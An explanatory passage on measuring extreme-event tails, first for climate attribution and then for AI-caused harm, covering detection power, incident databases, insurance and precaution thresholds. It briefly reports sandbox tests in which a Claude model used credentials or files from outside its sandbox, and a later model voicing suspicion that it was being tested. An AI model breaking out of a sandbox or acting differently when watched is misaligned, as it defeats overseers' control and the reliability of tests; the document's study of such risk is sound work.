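| 2 | 37% |

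By the time the signal passes Hawkins and Sutton's lower threshold, the old once-in-a-century year comes about once every 11 years.

Emanuel concludes that anyone planning for the next few decades should use the projected distribution of damage instead of waiting for a trend to emerge. This is sound advice if the projection is roughly right, but one of his four models projects a decrease in damage. Pielke, who thinks the projected increases are too large, accepts that an undetectable signal may still exist and leaves it to decision makers to judge how much it matters.

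### How researchers attribute a single event

Event attribution estimates how warming has changed the probability or intensity of an event that has just happened. World Weather Attribution, a research group formed in 2014, has published more than 100 such studies, many within days or weeks of the event. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out the group's method.

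The researchers begin by defining a class of events, such as three-day rainfall at least as heavy as the total that caused a flood. They then collect the largest value from each year of the record and fit a generalized extreme value distribution, the standard model for yearly maxima:

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and σ sets its scale. When the shape parameter ξ is positive, it is again the inverse of the tail exponent. When ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

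They let the distribution change over time by tying it to the global average temperature, smoothed over four years. For heat, μ rises in proportion to global temperature and σ stays fixed, so the whole distribution shifts. For rainfall, μ and σ grow by the same percentage, because warmer air can hold more moisture. The probability ratio is p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the event's probability under the fitted distribution at today's global temperature and p₀ is its probability at the temperature of, say, 1900. They repeat the fit on about 1,000 random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

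Climate scientists usually leave the event that prompted a study out of the data, because including it would exaggerate the trend. A subtler bias remains across studies, since researchers have fewer chances to study the kinds of events that warming has made rarer.

Philip and colleagues use the floods in southern Louisiana in August 2016 as an example. The analysis pooled 19 weather stations along the central Gulf Coast, each with at least 80 years of data. In the climate of 2016, three days of rain that heavy had a return period of about 500 years (95 percent interval 360 to 1,400), which makes p₁ about 0.2 percent a year. The probability ratio since 1900 was 2.8 (1.7 to 3.8), so p₀ was about 0.07 percent. Equivalently, an event of the same rarity had become 17 percent wetter (10 to 21 percent).

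A modest increase in intensity nearly tripled the probability because extreme rainfall has a much lighter tail than war. Near this event, the fitted distribution falls about as steeply as a power law with an exponent of 6.6. With an exponent of 0.53 for war, wars above a fixed size would become only 9 percent more frequent if every war became 17 percent deadlier.

The observations show that heavy rain became more likely as the world warmed, but not that warming was the cause. To test that, researchers use climate models. They discard models that cannot reproduce the relevant extremes, run the others with and without human emissions, and combine the results with the observations. When the models' results differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers widen the final uncertainty interval. In a study of flooding on the Brahmaputra river in Bangladesh, this widened the uncertainty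 for rainfall by a factor of 3.9.

### The shape parameter stays fixed

These fits allow the location and scale of the distribution to change but hold ξ constant. They therefore assume that the tail exponent has not changed, which is what studies of war try to test.

The reason is a lack of data. If ξ is 0.2, the tail exponent is 5. Detecting a 50 percent change in that exponent would take about 3,400 independent extremes before the change and another 3,400 after it, by the earlier formula for a generalized Pareto distribution with unknown scale. Even a single constant ξ is hard to estimate, and Philip and colleagues restrict it to between roughly −0.4 and 0.4 to avoid unrealistic fits. They note that only large sets of climate simulations can test whether ξ stays constant.

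If warming also made the tail heavier, a fit with a fixed ξ could describe moderate extremes well but underestimate the increase in the worst ones.

For heat, ξ is often negative, which means the fitted distribution has an upper limit and probability ratios can be enormous. In 2018, De Bilt in the Netherlands broke its record for the hottest day by 1.6 °C. The new record was above the fitted upper limit for 1900, so the probability ratio was formally infinite. Because that limit is an estimate, Philip and colleagues prefer to call such a day extremely unlikely in the climate of 1900.

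### What researchers had detected by 2026

The evidence is strongest for heat. St. John (2026) reports in *Europe is warming twice as fast as the rest of the planet* that World Weather Attribution found Europe's heatwave of June 2026 would have been virtually impossible 50 years earlier and had become about 200 times as likely in 20 years. A ratio that large is bound to be imprecise because its denominator is a tiny probability. The change in temperature is easier to interpret. According to B360 (2026), a similar heatwave in June 1976 would have had daytime temperatures 3.5 °C lower.

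In July 2026, the US National Academies published their first assessment of extreme event attribution in ten years. Their summary, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), gives the highest confidence to studies of extreme heat and cold and of large-scale heavy rainfall, and the lowest to studies of severe thunderstorms and tornadoes, which global climate models cannot simulate well, and of events with poor records. James Hurrell, the committee's chair, said that scientists had now clearly detected a human influence on extreme heat, heavy precipitation and combined hot and dry conditions, as Inside Climate News reported in *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*.

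Not every flood has a detectable trend behind it. When World Weather Attribution studied the floods in Assam, in north-east India, in August 2026, it found the rainfall trends uncertain and emphasised how many people lived in exposed and vulnerable places.

Accounts of the assessment differ on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Inside Climate News lists their intensity among the areas of high confidence. Smiley, Singh and colleagues, four members of the committee, write in *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave* that confidence in attributing climate change's contribution to these storms is relatively high. But Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or typhoons. VX News reports in *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* that the committee's chart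 puts tropical cyclones in the middle of its ranking.

Much of the disagreement is probably over what it means to attribute a storm to climate change. Scientists can often say that warming increased a storm's rainfall without knowing whether it made the storm itself more likely. Smiley and colleagues cite estimates that climate change increased the rainfall from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 by roughly 20 to 38 percent. In *2026/09/21 Typhoon Dujuan*, Faranda, Tang and Zanchi (2026) found that weather patterns like Dujuan's now bring about 5 to 15 percent more rain to the Tokyo region than in 1950–1987. They report no comparable change in winds.

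### Pooling and physics instead of waiting

The Louisiana study pooled 19 stations, which provided about as much information as eight independent ones because rainfall at nearby stations is correlated. An event with a return period of 500 years at each of eight independent stations happens at one of them about once every 60 years. Having eight times the data makes the interval for the probability ratio about 2.8 times narrower on a logarithmic scale. With a single station, the interval would have run from about 0.9 to 9 instead of 1.7 to 3.8, and the change would not have been significant.

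Pooling works only if the places share the same distribution, apart from differences that researchers can correct for. Philip and colleagues suggest checking that the average yearly maximum varies by no more than about 20 percent across the region. Pooling can add much less data on wars, because the list of interstate wars already covers the whole world.

Physics reduces the need for data in other ways. Researchers can use it to identify the variable that should drive the change, so they can fit extremes to global temperature without searching for a break date or testing for a gradual trend of unknown form. They can often predict the direction of the change too, which justifies a one-sided test and reduces the number of events needed by about a fifth. Climate models can also simulate thousands of years of weather, with and without emissions, while the real record covers only one century.

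The answer then depends on the model, which is open to objection. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) examines the statistical part of World Weather Attribution's method and finds that it can lead to inaccurate conclusions. Global temperature fluctuates naturally, and its relation to regional extremes is uncertain. The drought of 2019–2021 in Madagascar had too few data for a meaningful analysis. Philip and colleagues also acknowledge that anything else that changed as the world warmed can distort the result. In India, air pollution and irrigation affect extreme heat as much as global warming does. In Europe, changes in the roughness of the land surface seem to have affected winter storms much more than global warming has.

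Climate models can underestimate or overestimate changes in extremes. The climate scientist Michael Mann told Inside Climate News that models almost certainly underestimate the effect of climate change on persistent summer extremes. Pielke argues that projections of tropical cyclones vary so widely that one can find a study to support almost any conclusion.

The objection is weakest for heat, where long temperature records, basic physics and climate models all indicate a change in the same direction. It is much stronger for hurricane losses. Models differ even on the direction of the change, and if the signal takes a century or more to emerge, people will have to choose between the models long before the losses can show which one was right.

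## Can the tail of AI-caused harm be measured before AI changes again?

Severe incidents alone would probably accumulate too slowly to measure the tail of AI-caused harm before AI changes again. If AI caused five severe incidents a year, detecting a 50 percent change in their tail exponent would take almost ten years, even if the old exponent were known exactly. AI systems change substantially within months. Tests and minor incidents provide data much faster, but they are better evidence of how often systems misbehave than of how large the harm can become.

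### Detection time against regime lifetime

A regime is a period in which the process producing the events stays roughly the same. A change in the exponent is useful to know about only if enough events arrive before the regime ends. If the old exponent is well known, the smallest ratio of exponents that N new events can reveal with 80 percent power is

r = exp(2.80/√N)

At five severe events a year, two years produce ten events, which is enough to detect a change in the tail exponent only if it is at least 2.4-fold. If the rate starts at five a year and doubles every year, two years produce about 22 events, and the smallest detectable change falls to 1.8-fold.

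Changes below these limits can still be very dangerous. If the exponent starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 1.8, harms 1,000 times the threshold become more than 20 times as common. If it falls by a factor of 2.4, they become almost 60 times as common.

Assuming the old exponent is well known is also optimistic, because the previous regime was probably just as short. With ten events in each regime, the smallest detectable change in the exponent is 3.5-fold. Growth in the event rate does not solve this problem. If the rate doubles every year, the previous two years contain only a quarter as many events as the current two, so the analyst compares about five events with 22 and can detect only a change of at least 3.8-fold.

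The table returns to the easier case of a known old exponent. The figures are rough where fewer than about ten events arrive.

| Regime lifetime | Smallest detectable ratio at five severe events a year | Events a year needed to detect a ratio of 2 | Events a year needed to detect a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 49 | 143 |
| 8 months | 4.6 | 25 | 72 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 8 | 24 |
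| 43 months | 1.9 | 5 | 13 |

### How long does an AI regime last?

Whether the tail can be measured in time depends on what has to stay the same. If every new model starts a new regime, regimes last only weeks or months. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mythos 5 and 5.1 came in between, so a new version appeared about every ten weeks.

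Capability could also be used to measure how fast AI changes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that the length of task coding agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. They estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. They expect data on losses to become outdated within months.

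Behaviour can change just as quickly. Developers often test a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Using the older model's rate as an estimate for its successor would have overstated the successor's rate by a factor of more than 12.

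Some regimes last longer. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for change points in reports of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they found that the rate of reports rose in March 2022 and then stayed roughly constant for 43 months, through many generations of models. The same method found five change points in about six years of California's mandatory reports of collisions involving self-driving cars, so those regimes lasted about a year on average. Both results are about how often incidents occurred, and the severity of the harm could have changed at different times.

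Reporting delays reduce the number of events analysts can use before a regime ends. In the study's data on self-driving cars, news reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, although the fitted delay model implies a median of only about 17 days. Insurance claims can take a year or more to provide useful data, according to Trout and colleagues. If a regime lasts two years, with five severe events a year, and analysts learn the size of each loss a year late, they can use only five of the ten events before it ends.

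### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, had about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 more that the database's editors added between May and July 2026. That pace would add almost 600 a year, far more than the table requires, but not all of them would be comparable severe harms. The 148 include both a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony and a deadly strike on a primary school in Iran that reportedly involved an AI targeting system.

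The counts also don't measure how often harms occur. Of the 25 incidents in the roundup's political category, 14 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how common a harm is. Some newly added incidents also happened years earlier.

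A bigger obstacle to estimating a tail exponent is that most incidents have no recorded size. As far as Trout and colleagues know, public databases rarely if ever give exact losses in dollars. The MIT AI Incident Tracker partly fills this gap by having a language model rate each incident's severity for ten types of harm. In a trial described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models met the low standard of matching the experts' consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other.

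The trial report also warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale. If a model gave the worst incidents mid-scale ratings, the tail would look lighter than it is. Replacing the model could create a false change point if the new model rated only new incidents. The tracker's developers plan to avoid this by reclassifying the whole database.

Even perfect ratings would not fix the gaps in the underlying reports. MIT notes that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary, and that only 2 percent of the recorded incidents happened before a system was deployed. The database is therefore a poor source of near misses from testing.

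### Self-driving cars in the news and in official records

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where news-based data can be checked, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database that happened between July 2014 and February 2025 and were covered by 565 reports.

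The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the official records contained up to 22 collisions. From 2019 onwards, the correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting the database's counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20, which was still not significant.

The study then applied a scheme borrowed from public health that assigns each month to one of six phases according to the level and trend of incidents. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The two sources placed a month in the same phase 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

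The comparison's design guarantees some of this disagreement. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, but California had at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not match in those months. By the study's count of 85 months (its dates span only 74), the sources agreed in 13 of the remaining 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is a little better than the headline figure suggests, but still too poor for tracking risk.

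News coverage of harm can rise while the harm itself falls. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the official records fell almost to zero, but the study's news-based measure of risk rose in the following six months because the story attracted so much coverage.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. This rate is too high for California alone, because some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The rate seemed to fall over the period, but not significantly (P = 0.27). With 39 incidents and equal mileage in each half of the period, a test would reliably detect only a change by a factor of about 2.8 or more.

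### A severity trend with P = 0.078

Abraham and colleagues also looked for a change in severity. They weighted each incident 1 if its impact was negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe, then summed the weights for each month. The monthly total rose over time (P = 0.078), and they suggest incidents may be shifting towards higher impact.

The upward trend in the monthly total does not show that incidents are becoming more severe, because the total also rises when incidents become more frequent. The average incident has a weight of 2.4. The number of incidents rose by an estimated 0.006 a month, which by itself would add about 0.014 a month to the total. The measured increase was 0.011. The study describes the trend in the number of incidents as flat (P = 0.775), but its separate regression for count data finds a significant rise (P = 0.007). On these figures, incidents became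 more frequent but not more severe on average.

The ratings are also doubtful, because they measure impact on national security rather than injury. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. The three substantial ones were a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise accident. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 are not among them, so both must have been rated minor or negligible. As the study acknowledges, such a scale cannot show whether crashes became more harmful.

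Three substantial incidents in 128 months is about one every three and a half years, the same rate as large interstate wars. If the weights were real sizes, the drop in frequency from negligible to minor incidents would imply a tail exponent of about 0.5, and the drop from minor to substantial would imply 2.2. Different weights would give different exponents.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a statistical model, should interpret incident data. They demonstrate this by reading the reports and identifying when companies entered or left the California market. But they assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the distance driven determines the number of incidents. They recognise that their method therefore identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

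### Can older incidents make up the numbers?

Combining events from several regimes gives a larger sample, but it assumes that the exponent stayed the same, which is what the analyst wants to test. Pooling equal numbers of events with exponents of 0.5 and 1 gives an estimate of about 0.67 (see the section on Bayesian updating). At that estimate, 1 percent of incidents exceed 1,000 times the threshold, but if the current exponent is 0.5, the true share is 3.2 percent.

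A compromise is to assume that the exponent varies between regimes, but not too much. If exponents typically differ from their long-run average by 30 percent, knowing that average exactly provides as much information as 1/0.3², or about 11, current events. Even unlimited old data would therefore only roughly double the information available from ten current events. Estimating the 30 percent would also require several past regimes, each with enough severe events to measure its own exponent.

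Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is already getting heavier. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, blaming them for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

These examples suggest a heavier tail but do not measure it. The largest loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the exponent is constant. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025. If the exponent stayed at 0.6, that fourfold increase would typically make the largest loss about ten times as large. The lost contract was far more than ten times as large as the refund, but the refund was not chosen for being the largest AI-related loss of 2022.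 A better reason to expect heavier tails is that people now use AI for more consequential work.

Over the same period, their index of AI use grew more than fourfold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if incidents did become rarer relative to use, the tail of harm could still have become heavier.

### What wide deployment and repeated tests can reveal

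The wide use of AI systems is the strongest reason for optimism. If severe incidents start at five a year and double annually, detecting a 50 percent change in the exponent takes about three years, compared with almost ten if the rate stayed constant. Lowering the severity threshold can help even more. With an exponent of 1, a threshold one-tenth as high captures ten times as many incidents, which cuts the wait to about a year even without growth. This works only if the same power law holds for the smaller incidents.

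The incidents also have to be reasonably independent. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect can affect thousands of customers at once. If those customers' losses are similar in size, together they provide little more information about the tail than a single loss would.

Some of the ways AI causes harm may outlast individual models. Air Canada's chatbot invented a policy in 2022, and the recent additions to the AI Incident Database include many cases of lawyers whose AI tools invented citations. The losses in such cases depend partly on things that change slowly, such as how much money a victim can send to a scammer or how a court punishes a false citation. Pooling data across models is easier to defend for familiar harms like these, and hardest to defend for harms that only became possible with a new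 capability.

New capabilities can change conditions very quickly. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of Mythos, after fixing 258 in all of 2025. That is about 20 times the monthly average for 2025. A jump that large is obvious without a sophisticated test, but the number of flaws found does not measure how much damage the worst attack could do.

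Developers can repeat tests as often as they like, so they don't have to wait for real incidents. Testers need only about 20 independent scenarios per model to distinguish a rate of 39 percent from one of 3.1 percent with 80 percent power. Researchers can also extrapolate from ordinary outputs to rarer ones.

But a sandbox test measures how often a behaviour occurs under artificial conditions, not how much harm it could cause. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

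### How insurers plan without a measured tail

Insurers face the same shortage of data and still have to set prices. One solution is to limit what they will pay. Current policies for AI risks typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and insurers often exclude failures that could affect many customers at once. With a limit of 100 times the threshold, a fall in the exponent from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected payment per incident from 5.6 to 19 times the threshold. Missing that change would be a serious but finite pricing error, whereas without a limit the expected loss would be infinite at either exponent. Limits leave the largest losses with customers, victims or governments and do not reduce the harm itself.

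For losses within the limit, Trout and colleagues propose using tests in place of the missing claims history. Tests under normal conditions would estimate how often a system fails, and red teaming, or deliberate attempts to break the system, would show how bad the failures could be. Red teaming is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it cannot rule out failures worse than those the testers managed to cause.

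Insurers use scenarios to estimate losses from catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes as its model an exercise from the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The exercise describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and it specifies the wind. Insurers then estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and claims by injured workers.

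Carpenter and colleagues would repeat this process for AI:

1. One group writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, including what might have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost.
3. An agency combines the estimates with those for earlier scenarios and with real events, publishes the result, and commissions another scenario.

In their mathematical model, catastrophes arrive at random and have independent sizes, much as in the standard model of wars. But the model also divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. This counters what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

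An insurer or government can use a large set of scenarios to find which losses it could not survive, but not to detect whether the tail has changed. The probabilities are judgments, and the estimated risk may rise only because the scenario writers thought of more disasters.

Such judgments have sometimes been useful. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data but estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found this to be the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of one per 20,000. That finding depends on what counts as serious, though. Commercial plants worldwide have had about one core-damaging accident per 5,000 reactor-years, which is closer to the government's figure.

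### Acting before a change is significant

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Precautions taken on weak evidence may be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a harm that develops quickly. Climate planners have a similar problem, since risk can rise long before a trend is detectable.

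Decision theory offers a way to set the standard of evidence. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary precaution and M the extra cost of failing to take a necessary one. Taking the precaution has the lower expected cost if the probability of a dangerous change is above

F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If missing the change is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 20 percent, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

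The wait can be shorter when a missed change is worse than a false alarm. Suppose the analyst initially sees a 10 percent chance that the exponent has halved. If the two errors are equally bad, the evidence has to favour a change by 9 to 1, which takes about seven severe events on average if the exponent has halved. If a missed change is four times as bad as a false alarm, odds of 2.25 to 1 are enough, which takes about three events. At five events a year, the wait falls from 17 months to about six. If a missed change is more than nine times as bad, the analyst should act without waiting for any events.

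An analyst who prefers significance tests can relax the significance level instead. With ten events and the old exponent known accurately, a one-sided test at the 20 percent level can reliably detect a 1.7-fold change in the exponent, compared with 2.4-fold for the usual two-sided 5 percent test. But it gives a false alarm in one out of five cases where nothing has changed.

### The case against acting early

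A developer that applied a test with a 20 percent false-alarm rate to every new version of a model, with a version every ten weeks, would have about one false alarm a year even if the risk never changed. If each alarm delayed a release, users would repeatedly lose the benefits of a better model for no reason. Those benefits could be large. According to Trout and colleagues, the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4 percent over ten years.

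The formula also depends on M, the harm from missing a change, which is no easier to measure than the tail. With a heavy enough tail, an analyst can make M large enough to justify almost any precaution, as in the earlier example of spending trillions to deflect an asteroid that will almost certainly miss. Someone who worries about lost medical advances can make F very large in the same way. People have to state their assumptions to do the calculation, but it doesn't settle disagreements about them.

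A new regime may also be safer than the old one. Restrictions designed around Mythos 5's behaviour in the sandbox would have addressed a problem that had largely disappeared from the same tests by Mythos 5.2. The improvement might have come from work that a long pause would have delayed. Precautions can also fail. Abraham and colleagues looked for the effects of broad measures against deepfakes between 2022 and 2024, including the EU's AI Act, and found either no reduction in risk or an apparent increase. They suggest the measures did not reach the anonymous people using the software.

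These objections are strong when a precaution is expensive and hard to reverse, and when waiting would soon produce better evidence. Severe incidents are unlikely to provide that evidence if AI changes every few months, so the argument for waiting depends mainly on what tests can reveal. That argument is weaker for a pandemic, which nobody can reverse and society might not recover from, than for a chatbot's mistake for which a company can refund its customers.

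The threshold should therefore differ between precautions. Requiring companies to report severe incidents, as Trout and colleagues recommend, is a relatively small burden if the tail has not changed, so even a small probability of change can justify it. Blocking a widely useful model sacrifices far more, so justifying it takes a higher probability of change or a much larger possible harm. Reporting rules would also improve the data for later decisions, especially if they required companies to record the size of each loss and how much people had used the system.
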